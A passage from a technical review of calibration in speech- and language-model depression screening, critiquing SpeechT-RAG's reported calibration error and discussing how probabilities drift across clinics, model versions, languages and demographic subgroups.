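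The classifiers were also not very accurate. Of the 47 people in the DAIC-WOZ test set, 33 were not depressed, so labelling everyone "not depressed" would have been right 70% of the time. The ordinary network was right 71% of the time, dropout 70% and the Dirichlet network 74.5%. The difference between the ordinary and Dirichlet networks is about two interviews.

Wu and colleagues balanced the training data by taking many more excerpts from the interviews of people with depression. Like the extra weight in Kang and colleagues' study, this could make the predicted probabilities of depression too high, and the confidence-based ECE may not show the error.

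They then tested abstention by having the Dirichlet network make a prediction only when its confidence was at least 80%. Its accuracy on depression rose from 0.745 to 0.831 and its F1 score from 0.600 to 0.755. For Alzheimer's disease, accuracy rose from 0.800 to 0.920. Higher confidence went with more correct labels, but they do not report the share of people who still received a prediction, so we cannot tell how many cases a clinician would have had to assess. The accuracy estimate for depression is also imprecise. Even if all 47 people had received a prediction, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 0.83 would run from about 0.70 to 0.91.

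### Later studies

Dropout performed better in a study of a related task, recognising emotions in recorded conversations. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) compared six methods on the standard dataset IEMOCAP, including two that use Dirichlet outputs. The simpler of these two joins the features from different sources, such as sound and text, into one list. The other, EMT-DS, weighs the evidence from each source before combining it.

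| Method | ECE | Accuracy | Runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.147 | 80.3% | 1 |
| Dirichlet outputs, features joined | 0.089 | 79.2% | 1 |
| Ordinary network with temperature scaling | 0.078 | 80.3% | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.065 | 81.1% | 30 |
| Ensemble | 0.048 | 82.6% | 5 |
| EMT-DS | 0.042 | 84.3% | 1 |

Dropout more than halved the calibration error here, unlike on DAIC-WOZ. The simpler Dirichlet network did worse than an ordinary network with temperature scaling, so Dirichlet outputs do not guarantee good calibration. The ensemble did well in both studies and requires no change to the network's design. In *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026), Bayesian neural networks, which learn distributions over their weights, tended to be better calibrated than networks with dropout.

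*EviDep* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea behind Dirichlet outputs from labels to symptom scores. The system predicts a person's depression score from the sound and video of an interview. It also estimates how much uncertainty comes from variation that would remain however much the model learned, and how much comes from the model's limited knowledge. The researchers tested it on DAIC-WOZ and three other datasets.

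A class probability can be calculated from a predicted score and the spread of its error. Suppose a person's predicted PHQ-8 score is 8, below the cutoff of 10. If the error is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 3 points, the person has about a 31% chance of scoring 10 or more. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the chance is about 40%. If the model's estimate of the spread is wrong, the class probability will be wrong even when the predicted score is reasonable.

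Liu and colleagues found that predictions with more uncertainty of the second kind tended to have larger errors. When they degraded the features, both kinds of uncertainty generally increased. This suggests that the estimates can identify less reliable predictions, but calibration also requires the spread to be the right size. For example, about 90% of people's true scores should fall within their 90% prediction intervals.

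The neural methods can still be overconfident about patients unlike those in their training data. Grefsrud and colleagues tested dropout, two kinds of ensemble and Dirichlet outputs on the same artificial data as their Gaussian process. All were reasonably well calibrated near the training cases, but none consistently became less certain far from them. Dropout and the ensembles gave uncertainty estimates close to zero for distant cases. The Dirichlet network's average uncertainty on ordinary test cases rose with more training data, when it should have fallen.

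These were simple datasets with two features, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from them. But if screening tools behave the same way, an ensemble might give a patient unlike anyone in its training data a 2% probability of depression without indicating any uncertainty, while a Gaussian process with a zero prior mean would give her about 50%.

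## What did the depression study combining retrieval and a Gaussian process show?

SpeechT-RAG detected depression about as well as a specialised speech model on 35 interviews, without fine-tuning its language model. The evidence for its calibration is much weaker, despite an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0276. A separate Gaussian process produced the confidence scores but did not help choose the labels, and giving every patient the same confidence could have produced an equally low error.

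### Turning speech into timing figures

When Zhang and colleagues developed SpeechT-RAG, language models that accept audio typically processed at most 30 seconds at a time, while a DAIC-WOZ interview lasts 16 minutes on average. The team therefore converted each recording into timing measurements that a text-only model could read.

Their software first finds acoustic landmarks, the moments when speech sounds change abruptly, such as when the vocal folds start to vibrate, a burst of noise ends or the pitch jumps up. There are seven kinds of landmark, each with two versions (start and stop, or up and down for pitch), making 14 types. The software then measures the time from each landmark to the next. If a syllable starts at 12.40 seconds and the next landmark, the end of a buzzing sound like "z", comes at 12.48 seconds, the duration is 0.08 seconds. For each pair of consecutive landmarks, six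 statistics summarise the durations: the mean, median, standard deviation, interquartile range (the spread of the middle half), minimum and maximum.

Next, Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs whose durations differed between depressed and healthy participants. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every value from one group with every value from the other and counts how often the first is higher. If the groups are alike, this should happen about half the time. They kept the pairs with a p-value below 0.05. The pair in the example above gave the strongest result, lasting 0.099 seconds on average in depressed participants and 0.080 seconds in healthy ones (p = 0.00078). Some other pairs were shorter in depressed participants.

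Zhang and colleagues do not mention correcting for multiple tests, so some of the selected pairs may be flukes. Fourteen landmarks can form up to 196 ordered pairs, although many may rarely or never occur. If the researchers tested 100 pairs and none truly differed, about five would still have a p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, and even the strongest result would remain significant only if they ran 64 tests or fewer.

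The p-values are probably too small. With one value per person, the 133 healthy and 56 depressed participants in the whole dataset would allow at most 133 × 56 = 7,448 comparisons. The published counts for the top five pairs range from about 23,000 to 43,000, so each person must have contributed several values. The Mann–Whitney test treats all values as independent, but several values from the same person are not separate evidence about depression.

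### Choosing the examples and writing the prompt

SpeechT-RAG then selects training interviews to give the language model as examples. It ranks them by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one set of numbers helps predict another, and estimates this with a small neural network. A high score doesn't always mean that two interviews are similar, because two people whose timing figures rose and fell in exactly opposite ways would also score highly.

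Zhang and colleagues describe the selected examples as the ones most similar to the patient, but their formula averages each training interview's score over all the test patients, which gives a single ranking for everyone. If the software follows the formula, every patient gets the same examples rather than ones retrieved for that patient. The formula may be a mistake in the write-up.

The number of examples is also unclear. Another formula shows the software taking n depressed and n healthy interviews, so the best result, reported for "four" examples, may have used eight. Either way, a prompt with equal numbers of depressed and healthy examples can push a model towards overdiagnosis in populations where fewer than half of people have depression.

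The prompt lists each example's timing statistics and label, followed by the new patient's statistics, and Llama 3 outputs "Depression" or "Health". The sample prompt in the paper's appendix contains no transcript, so the model apparently does not receive the patient's words. It has to find a pattern in a few rows of numbers, which an ordinary statistical classifier could also do.

### How well it detected depression

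Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on the 35 interviews in the DAIC-WOZ development set, 12 of them positive. The table gives average F1 scores over repeated runs.

| Material in the prompt | Examples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0 | 0.528 | 0.517 |
| Transcripts, examples chosen by text | 1 | 0.458 | 0.627 |
| | 2 | 0.292 | 0.304 |
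| Timing figures, examples chosen by timing | 1 | 0.507 | 0.497 |
| | 2 | 0.601 | 0.624 |
| | 4 | 0.651 | 0.692 |

Without examples, the models scored hardly better than the F1 of 0.511 that would come from calling all 35 people depressed. Four timing examples raised the Instruct version's F1 to 0.692. A classifier would score almost the same by finding 10 of the 12 depressed people and wrongly flagging 7 of the other 23. Three more false alarms would lower its score to 0.625, about the same as the best text result, which the Instruct version achieved with one text example.

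The strongest baseline was WavLM, a model pre-trained on speech, which averaged 0.700. Its score comes from *Self-Supervised Representations in Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2023), which got its best results by combining several speech models. Kang and colleagues cite development-set scores of 0.80 to 0.83 for such combinations. SpeechT-RAG did as well as a good single speech model, but not as well as the best systems of the time.

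The comparison with text retrieval was not quite fair. Zhang and colleagues matched transcripts using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model that by default processes only the first 256 word-pieces of a text. Participants speak about 1,400 words per interview, based on Kang and colleagues' averages of 57 turns and 25 words per turn. Unless Zhang and colleagues split up the transcripts, they matched little more than the opening small talk.

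Prompt length may explain why adding a second text example made the results so much worse. If "two" means two from each class, the prompt held five transcripts, including the patient's own. The participants' words alone would then total about 7,000, which is probably more than the 8,192 tokens that Llama 3 8B can handle. The timing figures take up less space. The two methods also put different material in the prompt, so it is unclear from the results whether timing is a better way to choose examples or just better material to include.

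The older Llama 2 models had room for only two timing examples. Their F1 scores were between 0.516 and 0.563, compared with 0.173 to 0.249 from transcripts alone. Fine-tuned versions scored 0.488 to 0.636 and did better in three of four cases. Those scores came from the group's earlier paper, *When LLMs Meets Acoustic Landmarks* (2024), which also introduced a way to train language models on landmarks. *It Hears, It Sees too* (2025) lists an F1 of 0.695 for the best version of that method and 0.789 for its own fine-tuned model, which uses sound and video. Both figures are for the same development set.

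SpeechT-RAG has a practical advantage over these systems because it doesn't require retraining a model with billions of parameters. A clinic could replace Llama 3 with a newer model and keep the rest of the system, but it would still need labelled interviews to choose the landmark pairs, supply the examples and train the Gaussian process.

Zhang and colleagues also examined which parts of the prompt received most attention inside Llama 3. In the early layers, these included the landmark pairs that differed most between the groups, which they interpret as a sign that the model focuses on informative timing. But a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer. Their scoring formula is also meant to account for consistency, but it multiplies the average attention by 1 plus half its standard deviation, so pairs whose attention varies more between layers score higher. Changing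 a patient's timing figures and checking whether the label changes would be more informative.

### A label from one model and a confidence from another

In SpeechT-RAG, Llama 3 predicts the label and a Gaussian process classifier calculates the confidence. The classifier is trained on the timing statistics of the selected landmark pairs and estimates each patient's probabilities of being depressed and of being healthy. SpeechT-RAG reports the larger probability as its confidence.

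The two models can disagree. Suppose the Gaussian process gives a woman a 10% probability of depression, but Llama labels her depressed. The system uses the larger of the Gaussian process's two probabilities as its confidence, so it outputs "depressed" with 90% confidence, even though 90% is the Gaussian process's probability that she is not depressed.

When Llama and the Gaussian process disagree, the confidence attached to Llama's labels can be misleading even if the Gaussian process is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the Gaussian process has 90% confidence in its labels for 100 people, and Llama chooses the opposite label for 20 of them. If the Gaussian process is correct for 90% of the people in both groups, Llama is correct for 72 of the 80 people on whom the models agree and for 2 of the other 20. Llama therefore labels 74 of the 100 people correctly, but each label comes with a confidence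 of 90%.

One could instead report the Gaussian process's probability for whichever label Llama chose. The woman would then be labelled "depressed" with 10% confidence, which is a reason to use the other label. If the Gaussian process is more accurate whenever the models disagree, the language model adds nothing, but if Llama is more accurate, the confidence should take its answer into account. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models disagreed or how accurate the Gaussian process was by itself.

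In this design, the confidence scores come from the Gaussian process, so retrieval doesn't affect them. Retrieval can change the expected calibration error (ECE) only by changing which of Llama's labels are correct. The ECE was 0.0276 for the Instruct version and 0.0674 for the base version. If both versions used the same fitted Gaussian process, each patient had the same confidence score in both tests, and the difference in ECE came entirely from the labels.

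### Why 0.0276 is not evidence of good calibration

An ECE of 0.0276 is lower than a perfectly calibrated classifier would average on 35 people. If its typical confidence were 75%, that average would be about 0.06 even with one bin. With five bins of seven people and a confidence of 75% for everyone, the lowest possible ECE would be about 0.036, because the closest accuracy each bin could have is five out of seven, or 71.4%.

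An ECE this low is not surprising with a single bin. A classifier whose true accuracy is 75% gets 26 or 27 of 35 labels right in about three out of ten samples, and both results give an ECE below 0.0276.

Zhang and colleagues may have used one bin to calculate ECE. They give the standard formula with B bins but no value for B, and in the caption to their results they describe ECE as "calculated based on overall accuracy". This could mean that they compared average confidence with accuracy across all 35 people, or just that they did not calculate accuracy separately for depressed and healthy participants. Even with ten bins, most people could fall into the same one if their confidence scores were close together.

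A one-bin ECE can be almost perfect even when the confidence scores are useless. Suppose 26 of the 35 labels are right, which is 74.3%, and every patient gets a confidence of 74%. The ECE is then 0.003, about a tenth of the reported figure. But the scores don't separate the 26 correct labels from the nine wrong ones, so a clinician couldn't use them to choose which cases to double-check.

A classifier that gives everyone the same confidence could achieve a low ECE without using its test accuracy to set that confidence. Of the 107 people in the training set, 77 were healthy, or 72%. A Gaussian process that learned only this proportion would give everyone a 72% probability of being healthy, and therefore a confidence of 72%. If Llama got 26 of 35 labels right, the one-bin ECE would be 0.023, slightly better than the published result. That accuracy is realistic because the example with 10 cases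 found and seven false alarms, which has an F1 of 0.690, also gives 26 correct labels.

The base model's result fits the same explanation. If it found 11 of the 12 depressed people and wrongly flagged 11 others, its F1 would be 0.647, close to the reported 0.651. It would have labeled 23 of 35 people correctly (66%), so a constant confidence of 72% would give an ECE of about 0.06, compared with the reported 0.0674.

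The confidence scores could easily have been constant, although many other sets of scores would fit equally well. In the strongest landmark pair, the average durations of the two groups differ by only 0.02 seconds. If the software kept the features in seconds and used a length scale of 1, that difference would barely affect the kernel, and patients would look almost identical unless other features varied much more. Zhang and colleagues do not report the feature scaling or length scale they used.

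The study describes the standard deviations across runs as consistently low, but the Instruct version's standard deviation (0.0274) is as large as its average. With one bin, changing a single label from right to wrong changes the accuracy by 1/35, or 0.029, so a difference of one label between runs would be enough to explain that standard deviation. Like any measure of spread across runs, it also doesn't include the uncertainty about patients.

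### The calibration baselines

Zhang and colleagues compared their ECE with three other figures.

| Method | Mean ECE | Standard deviation as given |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.340 | 0.003 |
| "PWLM" | 0.183 | 0.009 |
| SpeechT-RAG, Llama 3 8B | 0.0674 | 0.0481 |
| SpeechT-RAG, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.0276 | 0.0274 |

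The two dropout results are very poor. Calling all 35 people healthy with complete certainty would give an ECE of 12/35, or 0.343. Zhang and colleagues do not report the accuracy, dropout rate or number of passes for these tests, so it is hard to tell whether the models did something like this. They also don't say what was in the prompt. If the dropout models were given transcripts and SpeechT-RAG was given timing figures, the difference in ECE reflects the accuracy of the labels as well as the quality of the confidence scores. They did not try recalibration, which might have removed much of the error.

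The PWLM baseline appears to be mislabelled. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a speech model trained to detect depression. In Wu and colleagues' study of confidence, which Zhang and colleagues also cite, PWLM stands for piecewise-linear mapping, a recalibration method. The figure of 0.183 is lower than the recalibrated results for both the ordinary network and dropout. If it comes from Wu and colleagues' study, it probably belongs to the Dirichlet network, which had the lowest ECE. The 0.009 would then be a standard error over five runs, not a standard deviation.

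The baseline also seems to come from different patients. Wu and colleagues fitted their piecewise-linear maps on the validation set and measured ECE on the test set, which has 47 interviews. Zhang and colleagues measured ECE on the 35 development interviews, which Wu and colleagues apparently used for fitting. The sample sizes differ, and the bins may too, so the gap between 0.183 and 0.0276 does not show which method is better calibrated.

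The table doesn't show whether retrieval by timing improves calibration, because it gives no ECE for text retrieval, or for Llama 3 without examples, with the same Gaussian process. Even so, the review *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) says SpeechT-RAG has lower calibration errors than text-only retrieval.

### Did information from the test patients leak in?

Leakage occurs when information about the test patients influences how researchers build a classifier, which makes its results look better than they would be on new patients. SpeechT-RAG has three possible sources of leakage.

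The most serious problem would be in the choice of landmark pairs. Zhang and colleagues write that they calculated the durations "across all samples". If this includes the 35 development interviews, the true labels of those interviews helped decide which timing features the system uses. Some pairs would then pass the test partly because they happened to separate those 35 people. Llama's prompt and the Gaussian process both depend on the selected pairs, so this would make the predicted labels look more accurate and could also distort the confidence. If "all samples" means all the training interviews, there is no problem. We can't tell from the Mann–Whitney counts which is true, because they are too high for one value per person in either case.

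Averaging the retrieval scores over test patients is a milder form of leakage. It uses the patients' timing figures but not their labels, so it cannot directly reveal who is depressed, but it lets the software choose examples that suit this group. A clinic screening its first patient would have no such group to average over.

The third source is the choice of settings on the development set. Zhang and colleagues report results for different numbers of examples on the same 35 people, and their headline figure is the best of these. The organisers have since released the test labels, as *It Hears, It Sees too* notes, but many researchers still do not report test results. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, assessed 66 studies that used DAIC-WOZ to estimate depression severity, and only 20 of them reported results on a held-out test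 set.

Kang and colleagues' results show how much this can matter for timing features. They trained a logistic regression, without a language model, on 24 measures of turn-taking from earlier research on deception, such as how long participants took to answer. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.746 on 33 development interviews but only 0.631 on 45 test interviews. The 95% confidence interval for the development score was 0.581 to 0.879, so chance could explain the drop. With a similar interval, SpeechT-RAG's 0.692 would be indistinguishable from most of the scores it was compared with.

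SpeechT-RAG seems to avoid a worse kind of leakage that affects many studies of depressed speech. Some researchers cut each recording into short clips and divide the clips at random, so the same person's voice ends up in both the training and the test data. Danylenko and Unold found this in at least six of their 66 studies. Their experiment showed that this leakage greatly inflates performance, and that without it their own model did worse than predicting the average score for everyone. In a separate review, *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues judged that 12 of 25 studies had leakage or were at high risk of it. Zhang and colleagues classify whole interviews and use the standard split, which keeps each person in one set. They also ran their system several times, which only one of those 25 studies did.

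### What later work adds

Zhang and colleagues published the study in July 2025 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. In the abstract, they present timing as a basis for both better detection and better uncertainty estimates. There seems to be no published replication of the calibration result. Kang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that timing carries information about depression, but they tested a different kind of timing and did not measure calibration.

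Results from a larger dataset are discouraging for speech features in general. Sha and colleagues analysed recordings from 773 people at US specialty clinics, 13% of whom screened positive for depression. The correlation between speaking rate and depression was only −0.08. Three kinds of classifier that used speaking rate and ten other speech measures did little better than chance. Sha and colleagues did not test the durations between landmarks, and their recordings were not interviews with Ellie, so SpeechT-RAG's features might still work.

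Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on DAIC-WOZ may limit how well their findings generalise. They also write that the system may not perform well enough for clinical use, and that any practical use would need professional supervision.

### Comparisons that would test the claim

Researchers could first compare SpeechT-RAG with its own Gaussian process. They would use the Gaussian process alone to predict labels and class probabilities for the same people, then report the AUC, the Brier score and a calibration plot. If these were as good as the full system's results, Llama 3 and the retrieved examples would be unnecessary. A logistic regression on the same timing features would show whether the Gaussian process was needed.

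The obvious baseline for SpeechT-RAG's confidence scores is a constant confidence of 72%, which has a Brier score of 0.19 when 26 of 35 labels are correct. SpeechT-RAG's scores should have a lower Brier score than that, and they should be higher on average for correct labels than for wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues could probably check both from their existing results.

Researchers could isolate the effect of retrieval by keeping the timing prompt and replacing the retrieved examples with random ones, again with equal numbers from each class. They could also use the same Gaussian process to produce confidence scores for the labels from text retrieval and from Llama 3 without examples. If the ECE changed only with the number of correct labels, retrieval would be improving accuracy rather than the confidence scores. Llama 3 is an open model, so researchers can also read the token probabilities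 of "Depression" and "Health" after the timing prompt. Unlike the Gaussian process's scores, these would at least come from the model that chose the label.

All these comparisons need more than 35 people. Cross-validation over the full dataset would give 189, but researchers would have to choose the landmark pairs, examples and settings again in each fold, using only that fold's training interviews. The chance-level ECE with five bins would still be about 0.06, so this test could not confirm an error of 0.0276. It could show whether the confidence scores vary between patients and whether labels with higher scores are more often correct.

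## Do calibrated probabilities stay calibrated in a new clinic or population?

Calibrated probabilities often become miscalibrated in a new clinic or population. If the only difference is how common depression is, a simple formula can correct them. Usually the patients, interviews or software also differ, and the clinic then needs local cases with known outcomes to measure how wrong the probabilities are.

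### Correcting for prevalence

Suppose a classifier is calibrated in a population where 30% of people are depressed, and it gives a man a 50% probability. Now suppose he gives the same interview at a general practice where 8% of patients are depressed. The strength of the evidence is the same, so by Bayes' rule only the odds implied by the prevalence change:

new odds = old odds × [new prevalence / (1 − new prevalence)] / [old prevalence / (1 − old prevalence)]

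His old probability was 50%, which is odds of 1. When the prevalence falls from 30% to 8%, the odds it implies fall from 0.30/0.70, or 0.429, to 0.08/0.92, or 0.087, which is about a fifth as high. His odds shrink by the same factor, to 0.20, so his new probability is 0.20/1.20, or about 17%.

| Probability where 30% are depressed | Same evidence where 8% are depressed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 8% |
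| 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 95% | 79% |

The correction subtracts 1.6 from every patient's log-odds, so it is the same as correcting the intercept. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) instead uses labelled local cases to find the constant that makes the average corrected probability equal the local prevalence.

The old prevalence in the formula has to be the one the classifier's probabilities reflect, which may differ from the prevalence among real patients. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes a model of hospital use trained on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. Its probabilities were far higher than the observed rates. For a depression classifier trained this way, the old prevalence is 50%, and an output of 50% at the general practice means an 8% chance of depression, not 17%. A prompted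 language model has no training set of patients that would give the old prevalence.

A clinic that does not know its own prevalence can estimate it from the classifier's outputs. Suppose the classifier gives every patient either 60% or 10%, and 27% of patients get the higher value. The average is about 24%, which is too high because the probabilities have not been corrected for this clinic. If the clinic guesses a prevalence of 20%, the corrected probabilities are 47% and 6%, and their average across patients is 17%. This is below 20%, so the guess was too high. If the clinic guesses 8%, the corrected probabilities are 23% and 2%, and their average is 8%, which matches the guess. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) describes this method, which requires a classifier that was calibrated before the correction. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence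 Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), a similar method gave worse estimates as calibration worsened, but they were still much closer to the true prevalence than uncorrected estimates.

### When patients talk differently

The formula allows the proportion of depressed people to differ between the two places, but assumes that depressed people talk the same way in both, and that people without depression do too. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) associates this assumption with cases where the condition causes the data, as when a disease leaves a visible mark on a scan. Depression does affect how people talk, but places with different prevalences usually differ in other ways. Depressed patients at a specialist clinic are probably more severely ill than those at a general practice, so their interviews contain stronger evidence of depression.

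People without depression can also differ between populations. Lin found that, among DAIC-WOZ participants below the PHQ-8 cutoff, those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were more likely to get a positive rating than expected from their PHQ-8 scores. At a trauma clinic, a classifier with this tendency would overstate the risk of depression even after a correction for prevalence.

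Calibration errors can be large when a questionnaire is used in a new population. In *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression*, a study of 676 patients with chronic illnesses in South Africa, only 42% of those with major depression scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, compared with about 85% in pooled results from other studies. A clinic there that used the pooled sensitivity and specificity, correcting only for its prevalence of 11%, would estimate the probability of depression at 42% for patients scoring 10 or more and 2% for the rest. The actual rates were about 60% and 7%.

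If depressed people talked the same way everywhere, sensitivity would not change between sites, so a difference in sensitivity is direct evidence against that assumption. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) found such differences with 11 open models. The models read the first 30 minutes of interviews with 373 people, most of them at high risk of psychosis, and rated the severity and frequency of each symptom. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, identified 93% of high-risk assessments and correctly cleared 58% of the others.

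That model's sensitivity to individual symptoms varied widely by site. At 58% of sites, it differed by more than 10 percentage points from the sensitivity at Melbourne, the largest site. In Hartford it was 38 points lower (95% confidence interval 11 to 66). Differences by ethnicity and first language were mostly small. The site differences may come from how each site recruited or interviewed people, or from small numbers of cases. They may also come partly from the labels, if researchers at different sites rated similar symptoms differently. The study did not measure the calibration of probabilities, but it concludes that any clinical use would require, among other things, calibration to local prevalence.

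### Moving a model to another hospital or website

A Swedish model that estimates the risk of suicide within a year kept most of its discrimination in England but lost its calibration. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* (Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 16,130 people who had come to an Oxford hospital after self-harm. Its c-index, a version of AUC for outcomes that occur over time, was 0.73, compared with 0.77 in Sweden. But 106 people died by suicide, 57% of the number the model predicted.

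Suicide was less common in the Oxford data (0.7%) than in the data used to build the model (1.0%). Adjusting for prevalence with the formula would have raised the ratio of observed to expected deaths to about 0.9, so the difference in prevalence explains most of the error. The hospitals also recorded psychiatric problems differently, and the Oxford data lacked one of the 11 predictors, psychiatric medication. After recalibration the ratio was 1.00, but Lagerberg and colleagues appear to have fitted and tested the correction on the same people, which almost guarantees that result.

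In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, researchers recalibrated a model with its first five months of live predictions and tested it on the next five. A statistical test detected miscalibration in the first period but not in the second.

Text classifiers can do much worse. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained BERT and three similar models to sort posts into depression, anxiety, stress and normal. Expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.06 on posts from the same collection as the training data, 0.20 to 0.23 on Reddit comments and 0.50 to 0.54 on tweets. The models labelled 41% to 47% of the tweets correctly, about the same as the 44% they would have got right by labelling every tweet normal.

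Part of this failure comes from the labels. The Reddit and Twitter datasets recorded emotions, which Pall and Yadav converted into conditions, so that sadness became "depression" and anger became "stress". The new posts were also much shorter. Temperature scaling fitted on a tenth of the new posts reduced ECE by 88% on average but left discrimination about as poor as before. Fine-tuning on the same posts raised the average AUC by 0.22. When a model ranks people badly in a new setting, labelled cases may therefore be more useful for retraining than for recalibration.

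### A new interviewer, transcript or model version

Calibration can also change when a clinic collects or processes interviews differently, even if its patients are similar. Lin measured how much each model over-rated depression on DAIC-WOZ and subtracted that amount from its scores on 86 newer interviews from the same laboratory. In the newer interviews, the virtual interviewer, Ellie, ran without a human operator, and software transcribed the speech. The correction went too far, lowering the median share of people flagged from 51% to 23%, although 34% had a positive PHQ-8 result. Score cutoffs chosen to match the prevalence of depression in DAIC-WOZ worked better, flagging 37%.

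Lin also changed parts of the software while keeping the interviews the same.

| Change | Median share of screening decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Manual to automatic transcripts | 5% (at most 37%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, compressed and run with different software | 21% (at most 35%) |
| Smaller to larger Qwen2.5 model | 21% to 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B | 73% |

A clinic that uses a commercial model over the internet may not control when the model changes, because the provider can update it behind the same interface. Calibration results for the old version then no longer apply. Lin recommends treating the system as a new instrument, and testing it again, after any change of model, software, transcription or wording. Local recalibration helps, but it does not make two versions interchangeable. After Lin reset the cutoffs using 40 labelled participants, two reasonably accurate configurations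 still classified one person in five differently.

### Language and dialect

A model's confidence can be much less informative in some languages than in English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, published in November 2026, compared 16 African languages with English on translated exam questions. Across seven models, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English. Accuracy in the African languages was half that in English. It is unclear whether the lower AUC is due to the languages themselves or to the questions being harder for the models in those languages, since confidence also separated right from wrong answers poorly on the hardest English questions.

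Platt scaling, fitted separately for each language, cut the average ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it could not improve how well confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. A model answering only the questions it was most confident about could answer just 7.6% of the African-language questions while keeping its error rate as low as in English. Recalibration did not raise that share, but a perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised it to 51%.

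These were multiple-choice questions on general subjects rather than mental-health interviews, but a depression screen could fail in the same way. After recalibration in a language it handles poorly, it might give nearly everyone a probability close to the prevalence, which would not help a clinic decide whom to assess. Dialects and accents may cause a milder form of the problem, especially if speech-recognition software makes more mistakes with them.

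### The 555-interview benchmark

Most research on interviews uses questionnaire labels, but *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark that uses diagnoses. It tested five language models on interviews with 555 adults, whom clinicians had also assessed with the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID). The interviewers asked about everyday life, stressful events and coping, not about symptoms. The task is therefore quite different from DAIC-WOZ, where the interviewer, Ellie, asks directly about past mental-health problems.

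Accuracy ranged from 0.49 (GPT-4o mini on anxiety disorders) to 0.86 (GPT-4.1 mini on depression). These figures make the models look better than they are. Only 14.6% of participants had depression, so answering "no" for everyone would have scored 0.85. For anxiety disorders, the same approach would have scored 0.73, slightly better than the best model's 0.72.

The benchmark did not measure calibration. The models answered only "yes" or "no", so there were no probabilities to check. *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) also reports only accuracy, recall and F1 for these interviews.

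The models' short written explanations suggest one way calibration could vary between populations. GPT-4.1 mini was less likely to answer "yes" when its explanation mentioned protective context, such as coping well, supportive family or continuing to work, and more likely to when it mentioned trouble functioning. Explanations for missed cases of anxiety contained more protective language, and also more words for symptoms, than those for detected cases. A model with this tendency might understate risk among people who keep working while depressed.

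The evidence for this is indirect. The model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and the researchers counted keywords, some of which may come from statements that a symptom was absent. One sample explanation for a "no" answer lists low mood and hopelessness as things the participant did not report. Some of the apparent symptom evidence in missed cases may therefore be the model's list of symptoms it did not find.

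### Calibration within subgroups

A classifier can be calibrated for a whole population and wrong for every group in it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all get a probability of 30%, and 20 of the men and 40 of the women are depressed. The overall rate is exactly 30%. But a clinic with a threshold of 25% would refer all the men, whose real risk is only 20%, and a clinic with a threshold of 35% would refer none of the women, whose risk is 40%. Calibration within subgroups requires, for every probability p and every group g,

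P(depressed | reported probability = p, group = g) = p

de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, found this kind of error in a model built from the health records of 16,159 patients in California. It predicts whether a patient will receive a diagnosis of depression within a month of starting cancer treatment. The model understated risk for women and Black patients and overstated it for men and Asian patients. Its AUC was similar for both sexes, so a comparison of discrimination alone would have missed the problem. The result for Black patients is uncertain, because fewer than 20 of them in the whole dataset received a diagnosis.

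The live suicide-risk model shows a similar pattern. In its highest risk band, about 1 in 176 Black patients attempted suicide, compared with 1 in 373 White patients. If the model gave both groups similar probabilities within that band, it understated risk for Black patients relative to White patients.

A model can be well calibrated across subgroups. In *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans*, the calibration curves stayed close to the ideal line for patients with low, medium and high use of healthcare. These groups were not demographic, though.

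Merely mentioning a patient's group can affect a language model's calibration. *Calibrated?* (2026) added patients' sexual orientation or religion to medical questions, which made the models' confidence less reliable. When the text identified a patient as homosexual, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by about 3 points while its confidence barely changed.

*Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* advises researchers to report calibration separately for each racial and ethnic group, with plots or ratios of observed to expected cases. Calibration is hard to measure in small groups. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, one test set contained 12 Black patients with a suicide attempt and another contained one. With 12 cases, a model that looks perfectly calibrated on average could still overstate risk by three-quarters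 or understate it by more than 40%.

### When questionnaires and clinicians disagree

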